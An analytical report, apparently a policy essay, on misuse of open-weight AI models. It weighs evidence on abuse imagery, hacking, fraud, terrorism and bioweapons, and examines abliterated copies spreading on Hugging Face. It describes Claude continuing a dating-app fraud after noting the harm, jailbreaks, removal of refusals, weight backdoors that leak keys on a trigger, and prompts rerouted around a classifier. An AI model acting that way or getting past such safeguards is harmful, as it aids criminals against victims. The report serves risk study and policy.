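The evidence also varies widely in strength. In a confirmed incident, someone independent has examined the harm itself, such as an illegal image. A threat-intelligence report is a company's account of misuse it discovered, and outsiders usually cannot check the details. A laboratory demonstration shows what a model can do when researchers push it, but not that any criminal has done the same. A forecast is only an opinion about what will happen.

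### Sexual abuse imagery

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022, is the standard example of a fault found too late. Transformer reports that people discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but copies still circulate widely.

The confirmed incidents are the images and videos themselves. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 to show realistic child sexual abuse. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the number of videos at 3,443, up from 13 in 2024. The total rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images,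 so the number of images probably fell by about a third in 2025.

The number of images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, or nearly three times as many per month. These counts depend partly on where the analysts look, so they are better evidence that the problem is large than of how fast it is growing. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

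Some victims are children whose ordinary photographs someone has altered. A British helpline run by the IWF and Childline received 420 reports from children about suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

The IWF's totals aren't broken down by generator, so they don't show how much of the material came from open models. Indirect evidence suggests that the share is large. The IWF describes offenders fine-tuning generators on photographs of abuse, or on a few pictures of a particular child, which takes little skill or money. A company that offered fine-tuning as a service could inspect the pictures a customer uploaded, but nobody inspects the fine-tuning people do on their own computers. These offenders could have used a closed generator only where its filters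 failed.

Better safety work before release would probably have mattered more here than for any other harm in this record. Keeping sexual images out of the training data makes a model much less useful to an offender. Someone could still train the model to produce them, but they would need suitable material and some effort, and many offenders want a tool that already works. The IWF now calls on companies to evaluate and safeguard models before releasing them, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 has already been released.

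### Cyberattacks and malware

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the best-documented attack campaign using an open-weight language model. The evidence is strong for a threat-intelligence report because the researchers recovered the attacker's session logs and configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent that used DeepSeek for its reasoning. The agent then searched for exposed servers, downloaded exploit code that others had published, and launched attacks without further help.

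None of the agent's own attacks succeeded. In one session it found 84 exposed servers running a program with a known flaw and attacked one that might be vulnerable, but that server didn't have the necessary setting switched on. The damage came from the hacker's manual attacks, which targeted more than 460 systems and succeeded three times. However, Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes.

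It is unclear whether the hacker ran DeepSeek locally or through a hosted service. If a company was hosting it, the open weights made little difference to this case, and the host could have noticed the activity and cut the hacker off. The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has collected scripts and logs from hackers linked to the Chinese government. The cases below come from NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Another security firm, CyCraft, found the last case.

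| Attacker | Model | Weights | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Open | Writing exploit code |
| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Open | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system |
| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Open | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains |
| Slime22 | Claude Code | Closed | Moving around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems |
| A small firm selling hacking software | ChatGPT | Closed | Building a tool to decrypt a stolen database of Signal messages |

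TeamT5 found that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The timing suggests AI contributed, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders, and the firm couldn't always tell which model they had used.

A closed model would often have worked for these hackers too, and sometimes worked better. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude in attacks and planning against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models, so ordinary closed models were good enough for a serious spying operation. The difference from open-weight misuse is that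 Anthropic found these users and banned them.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak cyber guardrails, while Western models take much more effort to get around. If he is right, better refusal training would have led some of them to use other models or slowed them down. It probably wouldn't have stopped a state-backed group, which can remove refusals or use a copy someone else has altered. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, a more capable open model, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

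AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This could last longer than refusals if restoring the skill takes a lot of training. It could also fail completely, given how much GLM-5.3 improved with further training.

Laboratory results are more alarming than the recorded incidents. Researchers have used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox's published fixes, whereas the agent in Unit 42's case relied on other people's exploits and still failed. That agent ran on an older, weaker model, so its failure is weak evidence of what hackers can do with the open models released in the second half of 2026.

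### Fraud

The largest AI fraud in Anthropic's September report ran mainly on Claude, a closed model. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or roughly 90 per user. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing, and a small model from another company suggested replies for these hires. This evidence also comes from threat intelligence, published by the company whose model the studio misused.

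Claude hardly ever refused. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that the user thought they were talking to a human. In a few cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued.

An open-weight model would have served the studio nearly as well, since flirting by text doesn't take a frontier model. Better refusal training before release would have done little, because a model that refused these prompts would also have to refuse similar prompts from legitimate companion apps. The fraud was exposed because the model provider could see a pattern across thousands of conversations. If the studio had run an open model on rented machines, its victims could still have complained to the app stores, but no model provider would have seen that pattern.

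So the lack of an equally detailed fraud case involving open weights is weak evidence that fraudsters avoid them. Fraudsters may well prefer hosted models because they are convenient and good at conversation, but one who runs a local copy leaves much less evidence for anyone to report.

### Terrorism

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on extremists' use of technology, had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which the perpetrators used AI as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate open models from closed ones, and they don't establish that any of the victims would have lived if the attackers had had only a search engine.

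In a laboratory demonstration, the same organisation tested how models respond to people who want help with terrorism. The first run, a pilot, covered 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed. Testers drew up 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them. They wrote each request in three versions: one that stated a wish to cause harm, one that gave no purpose, and one in which the user claimed to be a researcher. They sent each model one message per request, with no second attempt and no jailbreak.

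To decide whether an answer really helped, the testers ran equivalent web searches and compared the answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Nearly 2,500 answers produced these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that gave real help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that warned about the request, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
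| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by two models with their refusals removed | 89% and 100% |

The two altered models lower the overall refusal rate. Assuming every model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time. That is still poor for a test this easy, since a real extremist could rephrase the question or ask again. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning, presumably because developers had trained them mainly to refuse requests about the obvious dangers.

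Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, did best in the pilot, and the Chinese company MiniMax's model came close behind. A developer of open models can therefore do much better than most do, at least for people who use the model as released. The pilot included only four closed models, so it can't support much of a general comparison between open and closed ones. A cautious closed model would have refused many of these requests, but some closed models would have helped.

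Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that many of the expected uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an open model with its refusals removed fits that description well. It costs little, keeps no logs that anyone else can read, and no provider can switch it off. This argument seems right for small models that already run on an ordinary computer, but the largest open models still need hardware that few terrorist groups would find cheap or simple.

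The Washington think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*). If that is right, people who look only for a single dramatic attack that depended on an open model could miss most of the harm.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. The predictions are falsifiable, unlike most forecasts in this debate, but they are not evidence of harm so far.

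### Biological and chemical weapons

There seems to be no publicly confirmed biological or chemical attack that depended on an open-weight model. The best evidence of real-world interest comes from five threat-intelligence cases from Anthropic, all involving Claude. Anthropic thinks it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

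In one case, a platform let dozens of life scientists use Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later began sending biology prompts to more permissive models.

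Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those models had open weights. The case does show that someone refused by one model can take the request to another, so the benefit of careful safety work depends partly on what the least careful developer of capable models does. A permissive open model would be an especially useful fallback, because nobody could later withdraw it.

Another researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu viruses and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical. Many of today's open models are at least as capable overall as those two, so this kind of help didn't require a closed model. Data filtering might have made an open model less useful for the biology, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from tidying up a research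 plan.

Models have produced more frightening text in tests. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what testers could find online. Nine gave technically accurate and usable content, including procedures for making explosives. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which then produced recipes for chemical weapons. CBS News didn't mention anyone checking whether the recipes would work. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and this kind of jailbreak doesn't necessarily require access to the weights.

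Unlike these demonstrations, uplift trials can show whether beginners with a model do better than beginners with only the internet. The two early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited found no significant advantage.

"No significant advantage" can also mean that a trial was too small to detect one. Suppose a share $p_1$ of the internet-only group succeeds and a share $p_2$ of the group with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

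$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. If the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, that comes to about 196 people in each group. With 25 in each, the trial would detect the doubling only about one time in six. A null result from a small trial therefore deserves only modest weight.

To find out what open weights add, a trial would also need a third group that uses a closed model with its safeguards on. If the group with an unrestricted open model did much better than the third group, publishing the weights would have removed a real obstacle.

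### Why reported cases can't rank open and closed models

Most of the detailed cases above involve Claude, but that doesn't necessarily mean criminals use it most. Anthropic runs Claude on its own service, looks for misuse and publishes some of what it finds. For example, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody could produce a comparable figure for downloaded copies of GLM or Qwen.

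Let $N$ be the true number of cases, $d$ the share that someone detects and publishes, and $R$ the number of reported cases, so $R = N \times d$. The ratio of true cases is then

$$\frac{N_{\text{open}}}{N_{\text{closed}}} = \frac{R_{\text{open}}}{R_{\text{closed}}} \times \frac{d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}}$$

Suppose there is one public report of misuse involving open models for every 20 involving closed ones. If the same share of cases is reported for both, closed models account for 20 times as many cases as open ones. But if one in 10 cases involving closed models is reported, and only one in 1,000 involving open models, then open models account for five times as many. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the number of reports alone can't show which kind of model is misused more.

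Misuse of open models mostly comes to light through the user's mistakes. Unit 42 found its hacker because the hacker's AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. CyCraft found the firm selling hacking software, a ChatGPT user, because thousands of screenshots were on a public shared drive. Careful people don't make such mistakes, so the known cases probably make people who run models locally look less competent than they are.

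Others come to light because someone used a closed model alongside a local one. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes intelligence files on people. It runs on local models, presumably open-weight ones, since a closed provider wouldn't normally hand over its weights. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running. A Chinese defence researcher connected software for selecting military targets to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of both local models only because the users also wanted Claude's help with programming.

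Closed providers also miss a lot of misuse. Some of the biologists' traffic passed through a service that kept no data. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys, which mixed the attacks in with the legitimate owners' traffic. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Some misuse of open models, meanwhile, is visible, because many people use them through a hosting company that could look for abuse if it chose to.

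### Whether silence means safety

Some people infer from the short list of cases that open models are fairly safe. In December 2025, Transformer noted that there were still few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. How much comfort that should give depends on whether the public would have heard. If a type of harm has happened, let $d$ be the chance that it would be public knowledge by now. Hearing nothing then changes the odds that it has happened as follows:

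$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - d)$$

If the chance starts at 50%, silence lowers it to about 9% when $d$ is 0.9, but only to just under 50% when $d$ is 0.01.

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is good evidence that no open model has yet enabled such an attack. A lack of reports is very little evidence that nobody has run online scams on a local copy of a model, because such scams could easily never be traced to it. Many harms fall between these cases. A hospital hit by ransomware, for example, knows that someone has encrypted its files but may never learn whether a model helped, let alone which one.

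A lack of reported harm from older models is also weak evidence about newer ones. GLM-5.3 had been out for only about four months by early December 2026, and prosecutions often concern events from months or years earlier, so even a completely accurate record would lag behind what the best open models can now do.

### Whether silence hides harm

Nobody can watch the people who use open models, but it doesn't follow that the models must be causing a lot of hidden harm. Someone could make that argument however short the record of known harm was, so no evidence would ever count against it. The claim is worth believing only if it predicts something that people can look for, such as altered models on criminals' computers or a rise in attacks after a particular release.

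There is some evidence against large amounts of hidden misuse of open models, at least in hacking. Russian spies and criminal gangs kept using Claude in 2026, even though Anthropic might detect them and publish their methods. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. These groups would have had less reason to take such risks if a private copy of an open model had worked as well, so it probably didn't at the time. But Anthropic can observe only people who chose Claude, so its reports leave out anyone who was satisfied with an open model.

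TeamT5 collects material from attackers and their victims regardless of which model was used, so its evidence can cover both open and closed models. It found both in use and thinks DeepSeek is the favourite among Chinese hackers. This favours the view that misuse of open models is common and underreported, though it is one firm's impression of hackers in a single country. Most of the tasks it describes are routine, and attackers could have done them without AI, but more slowly.

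### Data that could decide

The most useful figures would come from samples that don't depend on a model provider. Police already seize computers in fraud, hacking and abuse cases. If they recorded which models they found on a random sample of those machines, including any with the refusals removed, researchers could estimate how often offenders use local copies. Police would also need to record when they found no model or couldn't identify one. For abuse imagery, the IWF could publish which generator made an image whenever the file data or the offender's posts reveal it.

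Two independent lists of cases could also give a rough idea of how many remain hidden. If one list contains $n_1$ cases, the other $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear on both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose security firms know of 40 attack campaigns that used local open models, police know of 30, and six are on both lists. The estimate is 200 campaigns, although the two lists together contain only 64. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful here because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. If the assumption fails in this way, the true total would be higher than the estimate.

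Companies that host open models could publish how many accounts they ban for each kind of misuse and how much traffic they check. Comparing those rates with a closed provider's would show whether abusers favour open models when both are monitored. The comparison would miss people who run models at home, but it would be much cheaper than examining seized computers, and the hosts could start with data they already have.

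## How weak releases spread through model hubs and markets

Several groups usually handle an open-weight model before most people use it. The developer uploads it to a model hub, other people compress or retrain it, hosting companies rent out access to it, and programmers build apps on it. People at every stage can add or remove safeguards, and the developer controls only the first stage.

### GLM-5.3 on its way to users

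Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. By November, other people had put several copies on Hugging Face with the refusals removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one copy that its makers advertise for offensive hacking. They say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. The maker of another copy says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. These are the makers' own claims, but they are believable because Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

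A start-up also sells access to altered open models, including GLM-5.3, through a web page and an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Its customers don't need their own hardware or to know how to alter a model. They can add their own filters, but the company hasn't yet introduced robust identity checks.

| Who handles the model | What they can see | Safeguards they can add | Safeguards they can lose |
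|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, and nothing people do with their copies | Data filtering, refusals, documentation | Any that it skips |
| Model hub | Uploads, labels, download counts, complaints | Login requirements, malware scans, takedowns | Access conditions, if it lets others upload open copies |
| People who compress or retrain it | Their own changes | More safety training, a record of what they changed | Refusals, licence terms, warnings |
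| Hosting company | Requests, answers and accounts, if it keeps records | Filters, monitoring, bans | Refusals, if it offers an altered copy |
| App maker | What its own users do | Filters, age checks, a narrow purpose | Refusals, if it makes an altered copy the default |

Some protections are lost when models are copied, even if nobody sets out to remove them. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that developers sometimes require people to log in before downloading, but third-party copies are often available without a login. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of copies to the next, while model cards get shorter and rely more on templates. A copy may therefore lack restrictions in the original licence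 or warnings in the original model card.

### How many altered copies there are

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR story carried by WXXI News. The developer of one popular removal tool, who is proud of it, told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads (article carried by The Irish Times).

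Researchers' totals differ because they count different things. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) started with 17,727 search results from Hugging Face and used GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of several models) and 178 datasets for removing safety behaviour. Nobody checked the sorting by hand. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 altered models up to September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", so some may be ordinary models for writing fiction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives the largest total, 17,104, but this is the number of models collected before the researchers decided which ones actually had their safeguards removed.

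A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer digits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. People make compressed copies of almost any popular model, and these copies inflate the totals without adding new alterations. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. If the same ratio applies to NPR's figure of 6,000, that figure represents about 1,800 separate alterations.

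The toolmaker's count of 3,500 may also include copies. Based on 10a Labs' monthly figures, the tool had produced roughly 800 originals by early March. That total could have reached 3,500 by May, but only by more than quadrupling in two months.

Even so, the number of original altered models people published each month rose from about 89 before the tool came out in late 2025 to about 338 afterwards. One person altered models from 72 different families in 79 days.

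### Who makes them

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Compression is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest has received about 3,000 requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them altered. Much of this redistribution therefore seems to be routine conversion that includes altered models among many others.

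Downloads are also concentrated among a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, 1,303 accounts hosted altered models, but the top five received 61% of downloads and the top 20 received 86%. The study doesn't show who downloaded the models, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads by user.

### What a download count measures

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of altered models. The toolmaker's tool came out after that count ended, so adding his 13 million would bring the total to at least 56 million. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

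Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it each time, so 13 million downloads could come from 1.3 million people downloading ten times each, or from far fewer people. But a hosting company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can share files directly or get them from another hub. Sokhansanj had no download figures for about 10% of the altered models.

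Download figures are also a poor guide to which copies people use. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models account for nearly half of the altered repositories but only about a tenth of their downloads. Yet the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies has 21.5% of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data. These two download shares are hard to reconcile, and the labels the study used to identify compression are often missing or wrong.

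Download counts don't show why people download altered models. Companies use them to test their defences, and some people just want explicit fiction or fewer refusals.

### From copies to apps

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. It classed 25% of them as openly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or similar uses. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools 16%. At least 110 of the projects mention Telegram, where people can talk to an altered model through a bot without downloading anything.

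Most of these apps are probably tiny. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of about seven each. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the removal tool came out, around the time Ollama, a program for running models at home, made altered models available with a single command. How easy the models were to run seems to have mattered more to app makers than how many there were.

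### What the hubs allow

Hugging Face's rules ban content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. People who upload models must also take appropriate steps to reduce the risk that someone will use them to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas also records that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

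Hugging Face's rules don't clearly ban altered models. Any model that writes code well can write malicious code, so Hugging Face has to judge what the uploader designed a model to do. In early October 2026, it removed a copy of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person, without those words in its name, was still available in November. Uploaders can easily get around a rule that depends on labels by choosing a less explicit name. But other models openly advertised for attacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one.

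Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value, both in what users see and in how models represent people. The company says it prefers users and uploaders to settle conflicts themselves and intervenes only when necessary. GitHub judges projects in context, looking at how their makers market and document them. It told the Financial Times that it allows code that could be used to develop malware because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers on balance.

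Enforcement looks weak even where a rule is clear. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations the year before, but many remained.

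Hugging Face also runs apps, called Spaces, on its own servers, so it has the same opportunities to filter them as other hosting companies. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven produced an undressed version. It found output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The group then put up its own image-editing app, which recorded requests without producing pictures, and the results suggest that a host can find abuse if it looks for it. The app received 1,081 requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, or roughly 50 requests, targeted a minor.

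### Why takedowns leave copies behind

A model removed from one site may reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reported that Civitai users organised to save these models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Copies make takedowns harder even on a single hub. Suppose the hub finds and removes each copy with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If there are $k$ copies, the chance that it removes them all is

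$$P(\text{none left}) = 0.9^{k}$$

The chance is 73% for three copies. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one prolific account's 192 altered models, or more than nine per model. With ten copies in total, the chance falls to 35%.

The real chances aren't independent, because a few accounts hold so many of the copies. Acting against those accounts would remove many copies at once, but it would also remove thousands of harmless conversions unless the hub separated them first. One of the three largest accounts, with 936 compressed copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that the account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

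People can also make new altered copies of a model with a tool that removes its safeguards. The developer of a popular one told NPR he is working to keep it available even if the hubs remove altered models.

### One fault, many products

A company that builds on another developer's model inherits its faults as well as its abilities. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites an experiment in which adversarial prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. An attacker could therefore develop prompts on a public base model before attacking a private product built on it.

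A fault in an obscure model rarely reaches an app. According to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), only 2.24% of about 2.56 million models on Hugging Face were linked to any Space (an app hosted on the site), and the top tenth of those linked models accounted for 79.8% of the links. These figures miss private products and apps hosted elsewhere, but they suggest that weak safety work on a few popular base models matters far more than the same neglect on a million little-used ones.

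It is often hard to tell which products share a fault. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Brand names can mislead too. Cisco notes that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights. Nvidia's documentation discloses this, but a buyer who sees only the name might not realise. Researchers can now infer a model's parent from its weights or behaviour, though a mistaken match could amount to falsely accusing someone of copying.

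### Copies that someone has tampered with

Someone can also alter a copy to attack the people who use it. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When a programmer's coding tool ran the model and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys. In a separate experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

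Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes both, which are laboratory demonstrations. The article gives no case of criminals planting a backdoor in a model's weights, but it does report real attacks that hid harmful programs in model files. These attacks work because files in an older format can run code as soon as someone opens them.

Hugging Face works with a security firm that scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. This helps against malicious files, but a scan for code won't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor only changes their numerical values. One method for detecting backdoors works best with the original base model for comparison, which is another reason to know which model an upload was built from.

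### The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 types, and advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". This means confirming that the file they received is the one the developer published before testing what it does.

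The steps come in this order because tests can only sample a model's behaviour. A backdoored copy might pass thousands of ordinary tests because none contains the trigger, but a cryptographic signature check fails if anyone has changed the file at all. If a model has no signature, the guidance says to record its integrity as an unresolved risk. It also warns that merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections, as fine-tuning can. After launch, companies should watch for new variants, newly reported vulnerabilities and new kinds of misuse, and keep filters and access limits that they can update quickly.

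This advice is sound, but it is easiest to follow for a developer's original files. Compression changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever compressed it would have to sign the new version. The company would have to decide whether to trust that person, who may be an anonymous hobbyist. Signing also doesn't make a weak model safe. An authentic copy of GLM-5.3 still has the safeguards that Anthropic's testers got past at least 64% of the time.

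In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, so it may soon be able to verify signatures and parent models on the site rather than only give advice. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, and verification would be compatible with that promise. It would help users who want the original model, but people looking for an altered copy would ignore it.

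### Why customers choose these models

Price seems to be the main attraction for businesses. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that, in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

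The ranking somewhat overstates their popularity because it counts tokens, and a customer who pays a fiftieth of the price gets 50 times as many for the same money. It also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Models seem able to succeed without weak refusals. The top five models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier MiniMax model had resisted every jailbreak in Holistic AI's test. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter. This is weak evidence about demand, though, because hosts may avoid such models to protect their reputations.

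Refusals do matter for some work. Hugging Face's own staff switched to an open model when closed ones refused to analyse an attack, and TeamT5 thinks weak guardrails attract Chinese hackers to DeepSeek. There is also a commercial market for altered models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, paid the creator of a popular family of altered models to make one for it. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged versions of that model, so it spread in the same way as the hobbyists' models.

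### Whether thin safety work is contagious

Some people argue that American developers should loosen their safeguards because Chinese developers have. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He pointed to 15 security bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. This example comes from one developer's account, not a controlled comparison.

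There is evidence of this pressure but not of its effect, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it cut a safety test because a rival had skipped one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese developers prioritise efficient models that others can easily adapt, and that their ways of making money may not last. The unprofitable ones therefore have their own reasons to release quickly, however careful their rivals are.

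Developers can also gain a competitive advantage by being careful. A bank that follows the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance has to work out what could go wrong and what evidence it needs, and a developer that publishes good tests saves the bank some of that work. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or large companies may produce both better models and better documents. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Moonshot decided to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, even though both companies were competing hard at the time. These actions are stronger evidence against a simple race to the bottom.

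Customers mostly pay for safety that protects them. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to insult people or leak their data, but it has much less reason to care whether a stranger can use the same weights to attack a hospital. Market pressure should therefore improve ordinary refusals and reliability more than worst-case evaluation, which mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers.

### Whether a careful release is better protected

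Careful safety work, including good refusal training, does little to stop people from making altered copies of popular models. In 10a Labs' data, 17% of the altered versions of Western models are based on Google's Gemma family, though Google says it tests its open models rigorously before release.

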